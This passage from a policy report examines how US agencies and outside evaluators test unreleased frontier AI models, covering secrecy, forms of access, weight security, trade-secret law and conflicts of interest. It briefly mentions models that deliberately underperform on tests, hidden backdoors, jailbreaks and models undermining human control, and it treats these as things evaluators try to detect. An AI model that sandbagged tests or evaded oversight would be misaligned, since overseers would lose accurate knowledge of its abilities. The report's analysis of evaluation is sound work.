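In late August it was still unclear whether any company had submitted a model. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models", but Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) pointed out that this access could include using the models for the NSA's own work. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on incident reporting found that companies still didn't know how to start a review or who would see their models. One source said the definition of a covered model amounted to "you know what I mean". Companies were working largely from memory because officials had not let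 them scan or photograph the framework.

By December the reviews seemed to have more force than the order suggests. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei doesn't name the models or say what legal power officials used, so it's unclear whether the 30-day process itself stopped them.

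Earlier events also suggest that companies find it hard to refuse voluntary government requests. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days while officials were still designing the framework, and that OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks. A developer that knows the government can shut down its models may treat a voluntary request as an instruction.

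### The case for secrecy and the case against

Attackers could learn from a published cyber test which flaws the government knows about, and a developer could train a model to score just below a published threshold. Results can also be sensitive. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. Other governments could have learned from a detailed public report at that stage which lines of research to pursue.

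The NSA kept the danger secret only temporarily. In December it publicly urged organizations to upgrade their encryption, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers had found weaknesses in some existing encryption methods. CERT, SEI's emergency team, handled software flaws similarly. Officials could set a date for reviewing each secret AI finding and extend the secrecy if the danger remained.

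Developers cannot check the tests, and they may not know in advance whether a model will need a review. Smaller companies are worse off because they were not in the meetings. Fortune (2026) found that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were.

De Mooy accepts that some details must stay secret but argues that the government can still publish the rules. Officials have done this with export controls for decades, publishing limits on encryption strength and chip performance while keeping their own methods classified. Hacking ability is harder to measure than the length of an encryption key, so a public threshold for AI would be less precise. Still, officials could say that they review models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in common software without human help. That would give developers fair warning without revealing any test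 questions.

De Mooy also wants written reasons for each decision, a right of appeal, and release by default when the review period ends. Release by default is riskier than the other two, because testers may run out of time to prove that a dangerous model is dangerous. De Mooy would let officials keep restricting a model after the deadline only if they could cite a specific legal power. The order creates no such power, so Congress might have to create one. An appeal would be easier to arrange, since a second cleared team could repeat a disputed test without making the test public.

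Some critics are broadly sympathetic to the administration's aims. In a letter, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, praised the NSA's expertise but asked officials to let CAISI publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He pointed out that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid insecure Chinese products. Other opponents have gone to court, and Hale (2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies in September, amid allegations that secrecy could hide corruption. The allegation remains unproven, but outsiders have no good way to rule it out without published rules or results.

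The critics are right that the framework should be public, but mostly wrong if they also want the tests released. Officials could publish the types of capability they look for, the maximum length of a review, and yearly figures on how many models they examined, delayed or restricted. This information would not help an attacker much, and it would show whether the voluntary process has become a licensing system, which the order forbids.

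### What a cleared center would add

A new center at Commerce would add very little to the testing of AI models for nuclear risks. Its staff would need Q clearances and the NNSA's consent to see weapons data, and they would probably work in rooms at the weapons laboratories. CAISI can already ask those laboratories for help.

Cyber tests under the order depend on the NSA's cooperation in the same way. A center without access to the benchmarks could run its own classified tests, but it couldn't tell a developer whether a model would cross the official threshold. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo, proposes bringing in defense FFRDCs as assessors. That would avoid some of this problem because those centers already work with the agencies involved.

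A new center could be more useful for tests that combine several kinds of classified knowledge with AI expertise. A weapons physicist may not notice that a model is deliberately performing badly, while an AI engineer may not recognize a correct answer about weapons. Experts borrowed from agencies also have other jobs, and their agencies may need them when a new model arrives. A permanent team could practice together and keep improving the same tests. Having that team in place matters particularly for a 30-day review, which would end long before an uncleared specialist could get a top secret clearance.

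CAISI could get much of that benefit by getting security clearances for 10 or 15 of its own AI staff and an agreement with one or two laboratories for guaranteed time in their secure rooms. It could also draw on the reserve of outside AI experts that NSPM-11 calls for, if officials cleared the members before an emergency. This would be much quicker than creating a center, but CAISI would still depend on the laboratories to honor the agreement when they were busy.

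If Commerce creates a center, most of its work should be unclassified. Foreign researchers could then work there, developers could see how the tests work, and the center could publish more of its methods. A small cleared group could handle the classified work, preferably near a laboratory that already has the rooms and experts the group needs.

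## Protecting developers' model weights and confidential data

An AI developer can let a government test an unreleased model without handing over the weights. In most outside tests today, the tester sends questions to the model on the developer's servers. The risk to the weights rises sharply when the tester needs its own copy, for example to run a classified test. The security of the tester's site then matters more than whether its staff work for CAISI or for a contractor, although the law treats those two groups differently.

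### What a developer could lose

The weights are the most valuable thing to steal because a thief can run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, a leading model from 2023, and an estimate of less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens. The thief can also remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor the stolen copy or take it back.

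A developer's methods are harder to guard than its model weights because they aren't contained in a single file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) identifies 44 ways an attacker could obtain them. Some techniques can be revealed by a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) warns that a tester who works with several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

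Testers also learn what a company is about to release and roughly how good it is, which would interest competitors and investors. They find flaws too, and a list of working jailbreaks is dangerous until the developer has fixed them.

Developers therefore want to share as little as they can. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need, once they have shown they can protect it. That is reasonable for trade secrets, but a developer that alone decides what is necessary can also hide embarrassing problems from assessors.

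### Five forms of access

The forms below run from the least to the most risky for the developer.

With "black-box access," testers send prompts and read the answers, much as a customer does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this as typical of current outside evaluations. Testers can find many jailbreaks and dangerous abilities this way, but they can't try every prompt, so they may miss a backdoor that only one unusual phrase triggers. If the developer also shares the model's written reasoning, testers can better tell a refusal or a deliberately poor performance from a real lack of ability. The developer risks little by giving black-box access unless it also reveals the probabilities the model assigned to possible words, which researchers have used to work out parts of a model's design.

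Testing **a version with safeguards removed** shows what the model could do for an attacker who had beaten the safeguards. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers frequently give CAISI such versions. The weights stay on the developer's servers, but anyone who stole a tester's login could ask the model for help with a cyberattack. Detailed logs and accounts that expire automatically reduce that risk. A developer can also let testers retrain the model over the same remote connection.

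**Testers can work on the developer's premises.** There they can study the model's internal activity, read the company's own test reports and question its engineers. Charnock and colleagues expect this level of access to give the most accurate results, because it can reveal dangerous behavior that prompts alone miss. The weights stay on the premises, but the testers see much of how the company works. They also lose some independence, because they use the developer's machines and may have to show the developer their secret test questions.

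A **shared secure enclave** is a protected part of a computer that keeps its contents hidden even from the computer's owner. The developer loads the model, the tester loads the questions, and the enclave runs only a program that both have approved, so neither side sees the other's secrets. This setup suits a fixed test better than an open-ended investigation, because the tester sees only the results that the program reports. Enclaves are also slow for very large computations, and current ones need everyone online at once.

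If testers have a copy of the weights at their own site, they can retrain the model as often as they like, examine any part of it and combine it with classified information without the developer watching. But the developer has to trust the site's guards, networks and staff.

FAS argues that CAISI needs to host models because some evaluations require full access to the weights. That is right for a classified test on a disconnected computer, but too broad as a general rule. Developers can let testers study or retrain a model on the developers' servers, through an interface that never releases the weights.

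Time can matter as much as the form of access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests for deceptive behavior, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team given a model's weights for five days might learn less than a team given ordinary query access for a month, because the first team would have no time to build new tests or check strange results.

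### CAISI's agreement with OpenMined

CAISI is looking for ways to test a model without exposing the developer's or the evaluator's data. In March 2026 it signed a cooperative research and development agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes open-source software for this purpose. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two organizations will study evaluations in which the data, the model or the test questions must stay confidential.

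CAISI and OpenMined plan to use OpenMined's PySyft, which lets researchers analyze private data without seeing or copying it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*. A researcher typically sends a program to the data's owner, who approves it, runs it and returns the result. In an AI test, this could protect both the developer's model and the government's questions.

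It is still a research project. NIST named no AI developer in its announcement, and the application it gave as an example was measuring how much AI raises workers' productivity. That is much easier to arrange than a test of an unreleased model's hacking ability. If the methods work, they would weaken the case for building a secure site to hold developers' weights. A contractor-run center could use them as easily as CAISI could, because the software is open source.

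### What the law protects

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority. An employee who breaks the law must be removed from the job and can be fined, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. The act clearly covers CAISI's own staff.

The act probably doesn't cover an FFRDC's researchers. It extends to a few outsiders, including people acting for the Federal Housing Finance Agency and private-sector employees assigned to an agency under one exchange program, but it doesn't mention contractors' employees in general. Congress could cover the center's staff by adding a line to the act, as it did for people acting for the housing agency.

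The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* section applies to "whoever" knowingly steals a trade secret to benefit a foreign government, so it covers an operator's staff as well as federal employees. The maximum prison sentence is 15 years, and a companion section on commercial theft allows up to 10. Neither section covers careless disclosure, such as a researcher talking too freely at a conference.

A developer could sue a contractor more easily than it could sue the government. *You Can't Sue the Government Under the Federal Trade Secrets Act* (Gordon, 2018) describes a company that tried to stop the Massachusetts transportation department from releasing trade secrets in its bid. A federal court dismissed the case because the Defend Trade Secrets Act doesn't allow a suit over a government disclosure that is otherwise lawful. That exemption also covers federal agencies, though a company can still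 use general administrative law to ask a court to review a planned release. A private contractor operating the center has no such exemption, and the developer could also sue it for breaking a confidentiality agreement. But a nonprofit contractor could hardly pay for the loss of a model worth billions of dollars.

#### Requests from the public

Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person", which includes a company.

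For decades, to withhold information it had required a company to hand over, an agency usually had to show that releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in June 2019, in a case about individual stores' food stamp revenue, and held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* notes that the Court didn't decide whether such an assurance is always necessary. The department still advises agencies to consider whether one was given, and accepts that it can be implied.

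The ruling had a limited effect on CAISI because CAISI's agreements are voluntary, and the federal appeals court in Washington had already protected information that companies volunteered and normally kept private. The new test would matter more under a compulsory program such as the one proposed in S. 2938.

A report that CAISI writes after testing a model is harder to protect, because the government produced it and a court might decide that some of the findings were not "obtained from a person". A cooperative research agreement gives better protection. Federal law bars the release of confidential commercial information that a partner supplies under such an agreement. It also lets the agency withhold the results for up to five years if they would have counted as confidential had the partner supplied them. That law covers federal laboratories, including government-owned ones that contractors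 run, but a center in its operator's own building might not qualify. Developers could avoid this problem by signing the agreement with NIST, as companies already do at MITRE's cybersecurity center.

#### Who owns a center's records

A contractor's files are generally agency records only if the agency created or obtained them and controls them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public inspection in an electronic format and policy on contractor records*, the Energy Department will also release records that a contractor holds if the contract makes them government property, unless an exemption applies. But the department releases commercially valuable technical data only if the government itself holds the data.

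That rule doesn't bind Commerce, so a new center's contract should specify who owns the test logs, the developer's documents and the final reports. If Commerce owned all of these records, the public could request more of them, but Exemption 4 would still protect the developer's secrets. The public might never learn how the operator ran its tests if the operator owned all the records. Commerce could own the methods and reports while the developer kept ownership of its own material.

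None of these protections is certain to stop a subpoena. The FBI used one to get SEI's research on Tor. Testers should therefore also delete a developer's data promptly.

### How secure a copy of the weights must be

RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five levels of security for model weights. Each level includes the measures below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
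|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Most professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Software that limits copying, an insider-threat program |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading cyber powers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, no personal devices near the weights |
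| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

The experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the highest. Some thought that SL3's measures would stop any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

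A nonprofit task force that includes security staff from the leading developers has since tried to work out what SL5 would require. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft would put the weights in an enclosure within an isolated network, in a building that meets many of the standards for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Shielded racks would block electronic eavesdropping, nobody could enter the most sensitive areas alone, and only approved, digitally signed code could run on the machines with the weights.

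A physical limit on how fast data can leave is one of the more useful security ideas for a testing site. The trillion-parameter model in the computing example takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Its agent test produces 10 billion tokens in 43 hours, or about 40 gigabytes of text at four bytes per token. A connection of 2.1 megabits a second could carry that text out as the agents wrote it, but a thief would need about three months to send the weights over it. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality, would cut that to three weeks, which still gives guards and monitoring software time to notice. The limit would do almost nothing to protect secrets that take up little data, such as a training method that fits on one page.

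The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Some of the work has to start early because chip designers need years to add security features, and Thiergart and colleagues find that current chips fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell, for instance, relies partly on the host computer's processor for protection, and chip companies generally don't promise security against someone who can physically attack the hardware. Shared enclaves have this weakness too.

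The draft also leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough. They can check references and monitor employees, but they can't run a government background investigation. CAISI and an FFRDC could both use the clearance system, which gives them an advantage over a private testing company without cleared staff.

### The proposed cluster at CAISI

The secure facility in FAS's plan for CAISI+ would be an SL5 cluster. FAS cites researchers at Gladstone AI, a consultancy, who think neither existing data centers nor AI companies could keep out a determined state. FAS concludes that CAISI+ should not host models at all if the government can't build a secure enough cluster in time.

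A testing site is easier to isolate than a developer's own systems because testers can disconnect their models and carry in what they need, while a company has to keep its models online for millions of customers. RAND expects that even SL5 sites will need special arrangements for models in commercial use, but a testing cluster could operate without those arrangements.

But SL5 may be more than most tests require. RAND points out that a thief can go after a less secure copy. If a developer protects its own weights at SL3, a tester's copy at SL5 adds little risk, but so might one at SL4. Developers may not improve their security quickly. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone won't get them to SL5. A sensible minimum is for the tester to match the developer's own security, and to exceed it when the cluster holds several companies' models or secret nuclear-related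 tests. Such a collection would attract attackers who might ignore any single model.

Commerce should plan a top-security cluster early if it expects to need one, because building the site and getting the hardware take years. In the meantime, it could leave weights with developers for unclassified work and use the weapons laboratories' existing facilities for the few classified tests that need a copy of the weights. A new FFRDC would need the same kind of site as CAISI+, and would have to build it unless its operator already had one.

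### Who keeps secrets better

The best-known leaks of model weights began with outsiders who had received a copy. RAND counts at least one permanent leak of a leading model, and perhaps a second, citing reports about Meta and Mistral. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and someone posted it online within about a week. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. These cases give developers good reason to be careful about sending weights to testers, though neither company had shared its model with security comparable to a government laboratory's.

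Government agencies have lost secrets too. RAND cites leaks of hacking tools from the NSA and the CIA, which both guard such tools closely. A jury later convicted a former CIA employee over the CIA leak. Edward Snowden was working for a contractor when he copied NSA files in 2013.

Contractor-run research centers have also had breaches. In 2023 hackers stole personal data on about 45,000 people from a system used by Idaho National Laboratory. In April 2024 MITRE disclosed that hackers working for a foreign state had broken into one of its research networks, which was unclassified. A new AI center would also do most of its work on an unclassified network.

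Technology companies have no better security record. Hackers stole source code from Microsoft in 2022, and in 2023 an intruder read internal discussions at OpenAI. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own computers and laptops, but that this would probably become less common.

These cases can't show which kind of organization is safest. National security experts told RAND that most well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Organizations also follow different disclosure rules, and the NSA attracts more skilled attackers than a small testing office does. None of the cases involved a government tester losing an unreleased model, the event developers most want to predict.

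The breaches show that both public employees and contractors' staff can leak secrets, and that extra copies create more opportunities for a leak. RAND's experts disagreed about how far to cut the number of people with access to weights, and some wanted it in the low tens. A testing team could meet that limit more easily than a large developer. Before sending its weights anywhere, a developer should ask how many people could reach them and how quickly someone would notice a large transfer, because it would learn more about the risk from the answers than from knowing who employs the staff.

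## Conflicts of interest and neutrality

A tester can keep a developer's secrets and still have a reason to judge the developer's model leniently. FAS says that an FFRDC would be "independent of commercial interests". This is mostly true of the center's income, because the government pays for its work. The claim is less convincing for the center's staff, who may own shares in AI companies, and for the national laboratories, which use those companies' models. The sponsor may also want American AI products to succeed.

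### Three kinds of organizational conflict

Officials and judges sort organizational conflicts of interest into three kinds. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, these categories developed through case law:

- Biased ground rules: a company helps write the rules for a contract and then tries to win it. For example, a testing firm might help NIST draft the requirements for an AI evaluation contract and favor its own software.
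- Unequal access to information: a company learns something from government work that gives it an unfair advantage. An evaluator that has seen several developers' unreleased models could use that knowledge when it bids to supply an agency with its own model.
- Impaired objectivity: a company has to judge something that affects its other interests. A firm might test a model for the government while selling training data to the model's developer, so a bad report could cost it a customer.

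The first two mainly concern fairness between bidders. Impaired objectivity matters most for AI safety, because it could lead a tester to approve a dangerous model. It is also the hardest to fix, because a company's "firewall" that stops one team from seeing another's files does little if both teams depend on the same customer.

In December 2022 Congress ordered the FAR Council to update its rules on organizational conflicts of interest. Haynes Boone's *Preventing the Fox from Guarding the Henhouse* reports that the law followed public anger at a consultancy that had advised drug companies and their federal regulator at the same time. According to Schwabe's *Understanding the Proposed Updates to Organizational Conflict of Interest Rules*, the law required the council to define the three kinds of conflict and give examples, including some about contractors' relationships with private and foreign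 organizations. The council's January 2025 proposal in the Federal Register would also let contracting officers consider a company's professional standards and its procedures for preventing conflicts.

The overhaul of federal purchasing rules left that proposal out. Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27 and 45* says the council planned to deal with it separately. Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026) reports that the council then proposed a formal version of the new Part 3, which covers improper business practices, on 23 June 2026. Almost four years after Congress asked for better conflict rules, agencies still mostly rely on the older ones in subpart 9.5.

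Under those rules, a contracting officer looks for conflicts before awarding a contract. Losing bidders sometimes find other conflicts and raise them in protests. The officer can reject a bidder, limit its future contracts, require a firewall or give the sensitive part of the work to someone else. A senior official can waive a rule if applying it would not serve the government's interest. The rules do not let companies evaluate their own products, or a competitor's, without safeguards.

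### The stricter duty on an FFRDC

An ordinary contractor can have a conflict of interest if the agency accepts its plan for managing the conflict, but an FFRDC must be free of such conflicts. FFRDCs are also barred from competing with private firms for federal research contracts, which removes much of the temptation to write biased rules or misuse confidential information.

The regulation doesn't say how a sponsor should check that a center is free of conflicts, so the sponsor decides what to ask about, what to write into the sponsoring agreement, and how closely to check for conflicts during the five-year review. A university could, for example, run the center while its computer science department accepts research grants and free computing from the developers that the center tests.

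Commerce could close that gap by requiring the operator's parent organization to disclose all money, equity and computing it receives from AI developers. It could also limit this support. A total ban would be simpler but might exclude most of the universities that know enough about AI to run the center.

### Shares, outside work and job moves

Federal employees face stricter conflict-of-interest rules than contractors' employees do. A federal employee commits a crime by working on a specific matter that would affect their own financial interests or those of a spouse or minor child. Small holdings in publicly traded companies are exempt, and an agency can grant a waiver. Similar rules apply automatically to a contractor's employees only if they are on loan to an agency.

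| Situation | CAISI employee | FFRDC employee |
|---|---|---|
| Owns shares in a developer | Must usually sell them, get a waiver or stay out of matters affecting the developer | Depends on the contract and the operator's policy |
| Recently worked for a developer | Normally stays out of cases involving it for a year | Depends on the contract and the operator's policy |
| Has outside income | May not accept private pay for government duties | Depends on the contract and the operator's policy |
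| Leaves to join a developer | May join, but may never represent it to the government on a specific matter the employee worked on | No general federal restriction |

The purchasing rules require a contractor to stop "covered employees" from using non-public information for personal gain, and to have them sign confidentiality agreements. But these rules are for people who help the government buy things, so they probably cover someone who advises an agency on which model to purchase, but probably not someone who tests whether a model could help build a weapon. The overhaul did little to close this gap, since Crowell & Moring's *Focus Points* finds that it left most of Part 3's requirements unchanged in substance.

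FAS mentions that top researchers may own shares in private companies, which makes it harder for the government to employ them. An FFRDC could hire them more easily, but mainly because the criminal conflict-of-interest law wouldn't apply. If a former Anthropic researcher still owned $2 million of its shares, CAISI would have to keep them away from tests of Anthropic's models unless they sold the shares or got a waiver. An FFRDC with a weak conflict-of-interest policy could assign the same researcher to test Anthropic's next model.

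A strict FFRDC might have more trouble than CAISI persuading the researcher to sell their shares. A federal employee who sells shares to avoid a conflict can often defer the capital gains tax by reinvesting in government bonds or diversified funds, but an employee of an ordinary contractor can't. Congress could extend this tax rule to the center's staff and, in return, subject them to the same conflict laws as officials.

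Future jobs for the center's testers are a harder problem, because the best-paid work for an experienced tester is usually at the companies whose models the tester evaluates. The official rules prohibit some kinds of lobbying after a tester leaves, but they don't stop a tester from going easy on a likely employer. Commerce could require senior testers to report job talks with developers and to stop working on those developers' models while the talks continue. A long ban on joining a developer would deter misconduct but also discourage people from applying to the center.

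### Laboratories that use the models they test

The national laboratories are customers and partners of the companies whose models they would evaluate. In July 2024 Los Alamos announced that it would work with OpenAI to measure how much GPT-4o could help people with biology experiments. Six months later OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on Los Alamos's Venado supercomputer for use by all three nuclear weapons laboratories. In July 2025 Lawrence Livermore made Anthropic's Claude available to its entire staff of about 10,000, while the laboratory's sponsor, the NNSA, was working with Anthropic on nuclear risks.

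The Genesis Mission has made these ties closer. In December 2025 the Energy Department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Google offered scientists at all 17 laboratories access to its "AI co-scientist", a system that helps generate research ideas.

Using a model isn't much of a conflict by itself. A customer wants to know about a product's faults, and scientists who use a model every day may notice problems that outsiders miss. The conflict is more serious when laboratory staff help a company improve a model, or have promised their superiors that it will speed up research, because they might then have to report that their own project is dangerous.

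Laboratories have exaggerated the promise of their own work. In the 1980s Edward Teller, a founder of Livermore, told officials that the laboratory's X-ray laser for missile defense was close to practical use. Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons program, considered this misleading and wrote a correction, but the director wouldn't send it. Woodruff resigned from his post in 1985, and the laser never became a weapon. Livermore's status as an FFRDC did not ensure that the government heard the more cautious view.

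The Energy Department could send each test to a laboratory that has no agreement with the developer, but the Genesis partnerships are now so broad that such a laboratory may not exist. It would be more practical to keep testers off joint projects with the companies they test and have a second laboratory repeat the most important tests. Los Alamos and Livermore already have experience checking each other's work through their reviews of nuclear warheads.

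An institute inside government can also have a conflict of interest. In 2025 UK AISI's parent ministry signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to explore using their models in public services. If UK AISI found a serious flaw in one of those models, the finding could embarrass its own ministry.

### Scale AI as an evaluator

In February 2025 Scale AI announced that it would develop tests with the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, and run them for developers. The company described a division of labor in which the government creates benchmarks and "independent entities" do the technical testing. But Scale's main business was supplying training data to AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. If it tested their models, it would be judging its own customers, which is a clear case of impaired objectivity.

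The conflict grew four months later, when Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in Scale for a 49% stake. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Google and OpenAI moved away from Scale as a supplier, reportedly in part because they didn't want a company so close to Meta to see their plans.

CAISI continued to work with Scale, and the two released the DualChem chemistry test in 2026. Developers aren't supposed to see the test's questions, but Meta, one of those developers, owns almost half of Scale. Meta's shares carry no votes, and there is no public evidence that Scale has given Meta the questions or favored its models. A rival whose model scores badly would still have reason to ask who can see the questions.

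Another weakness of the Scale AI agreement was that a developer could take the tests and then choose whether to share the results with the institute, which would make it easy to share only good results.

The purchasing rules might not have prevented any of this, because they apply only when the government buys something, and DualChem came from a cooperative research agreement. An FFRDC would be better here because its duty to be free of conflicts would apply from the start. CAISI could also get much of this benefit by adding conflict rules to its research agreements, including a right to end an agreement if a developer buys a stake in the partner.

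### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting outside evaluators to their offices. The evaluators get deeper access than most outside testers have had, but the companies choose the evaluators and can end the work.

Anthropic is paying one of its independent evaluators, the consultancy Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and the two companies are jointly funding Anthropic's "Claude Center of Excellence" at Accenture to design products for clients. These ties fit poorly with Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says evaluators should be independent and hold no equity in the company they evaluate.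 Anthropic, which would be subject to publicly funded testing, says that pooled or government funding would be better. This is a good argument for such testing.

The other arrangements involve less money from the developers. METR depends on donations, although AI companies have given it access to models and free use of them. OpenAI is covering computing costs for Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, but Transluce is taking no payment. The terms differ in other ways too:

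| Evaluator | Work and access | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with access much like an employee's | METR publishes; Anthropic can't block a report but can require redactions in set categories |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Attacks new models and tests alignment and safeguards | More limited publication rights than METR's |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, studying whether models undermine human control | Apollo publishes two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
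| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks of access to selected models and internal tests | Transluce controls its report; OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Studies models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Goodfire publishes some findings during the project |

#### How much the evaluators can publish

An evaluator's right to publish is worth less if the company can remove the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, which is much broader than the set categories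 of redaction in its October announcement.

METR could at least tell readers that material had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on that material. It also disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This shows that an evaluator with close ties to a company can still reach an unwelcome conclusion.

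METR's terms have improved since its pilot with several companies earlier in the year. In that pilot, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), any company could withdraw partway through, and METR explicitly noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.

OpenAI's evaluators have other restrictions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. OpenAI also has to approve the staff Transluce sends. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) says Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI isn't supposed to request redactions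 just because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo can explain publicly how the conditions limited its work.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them. A delay is reasonable for a jailbreak that criminals could copy, provided there is a deadline, but it makes less sense for a finding that the company's safety policy is inadequate.

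#### Who counts as independent

Critics object to evaluators' personal ties to AI companies as well as the terms they work under. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Applying that standard to AI evaluators would improve confidence in their results. But the Frontier Model Forum says few organizations can do rigorous and secure assessments, so a strict ban on personal ties could exclude many of the most capable testers. It would be better to remove individuals from particular cases than to disqualify the whole organization.

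Goodfire's work at OpenAI raises a different concern, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it look more like consulting than an independent audit. Mowshowitz also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. Goodfire's work may still make the models safer, but the public should not treat it as an independent evaluation.

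Many AI safety researchers think OpenAI has fallen far short of its promise of employee-level access, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Negotiations were difficult at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies sought significant control over publication because they feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One idea was to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If each testing organization could serve only one developer, it would depend more on that developer and find it harder to compare companies. Applying the rule to individual staff would protect secrets with less of either problem.

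### Donors to a nonprofit operator

An evaluator funded by donations does not need fees from developers, but its donors may have a financial interest in a developer. Jaan Tallinn, for example, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021 and is a major funder of AI safety research. Such a donor may want tough evaluations, but the evaluator would still know that a damaging report could reduce the donor's wealth.

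Donations to AI evaluators can be large enough to raise concerns about conflicts of interest. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, roughly seven times CAISI's annual allocation. An FFRDC contract would fund the center's work with public money, but a nonprofit operator might still rely on donors for the rest of its budget. Commerce should ask bidders to list their large donors and any known stakes those donors have in AI developers. It could also bar donors from paying for the center's tests or supplementing its testers' salaries.

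### When the sponsor wants the product to succeed

An FFRDC answers to a sponsor that may have reasons to favor a model even without political pressure. The export work that FAS plans for NAIL is one example, because a report that an American model is unsafe could hurt sales abroad, and a report that a chip is dangerous could block a sale.

The government may also earn money from the exports it licenses. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licenses. A laboratory that advised on such licenses would be working for a department with a financial reason to approve them. The Energy Department has a similar interest in the success of the Genesis Mission.

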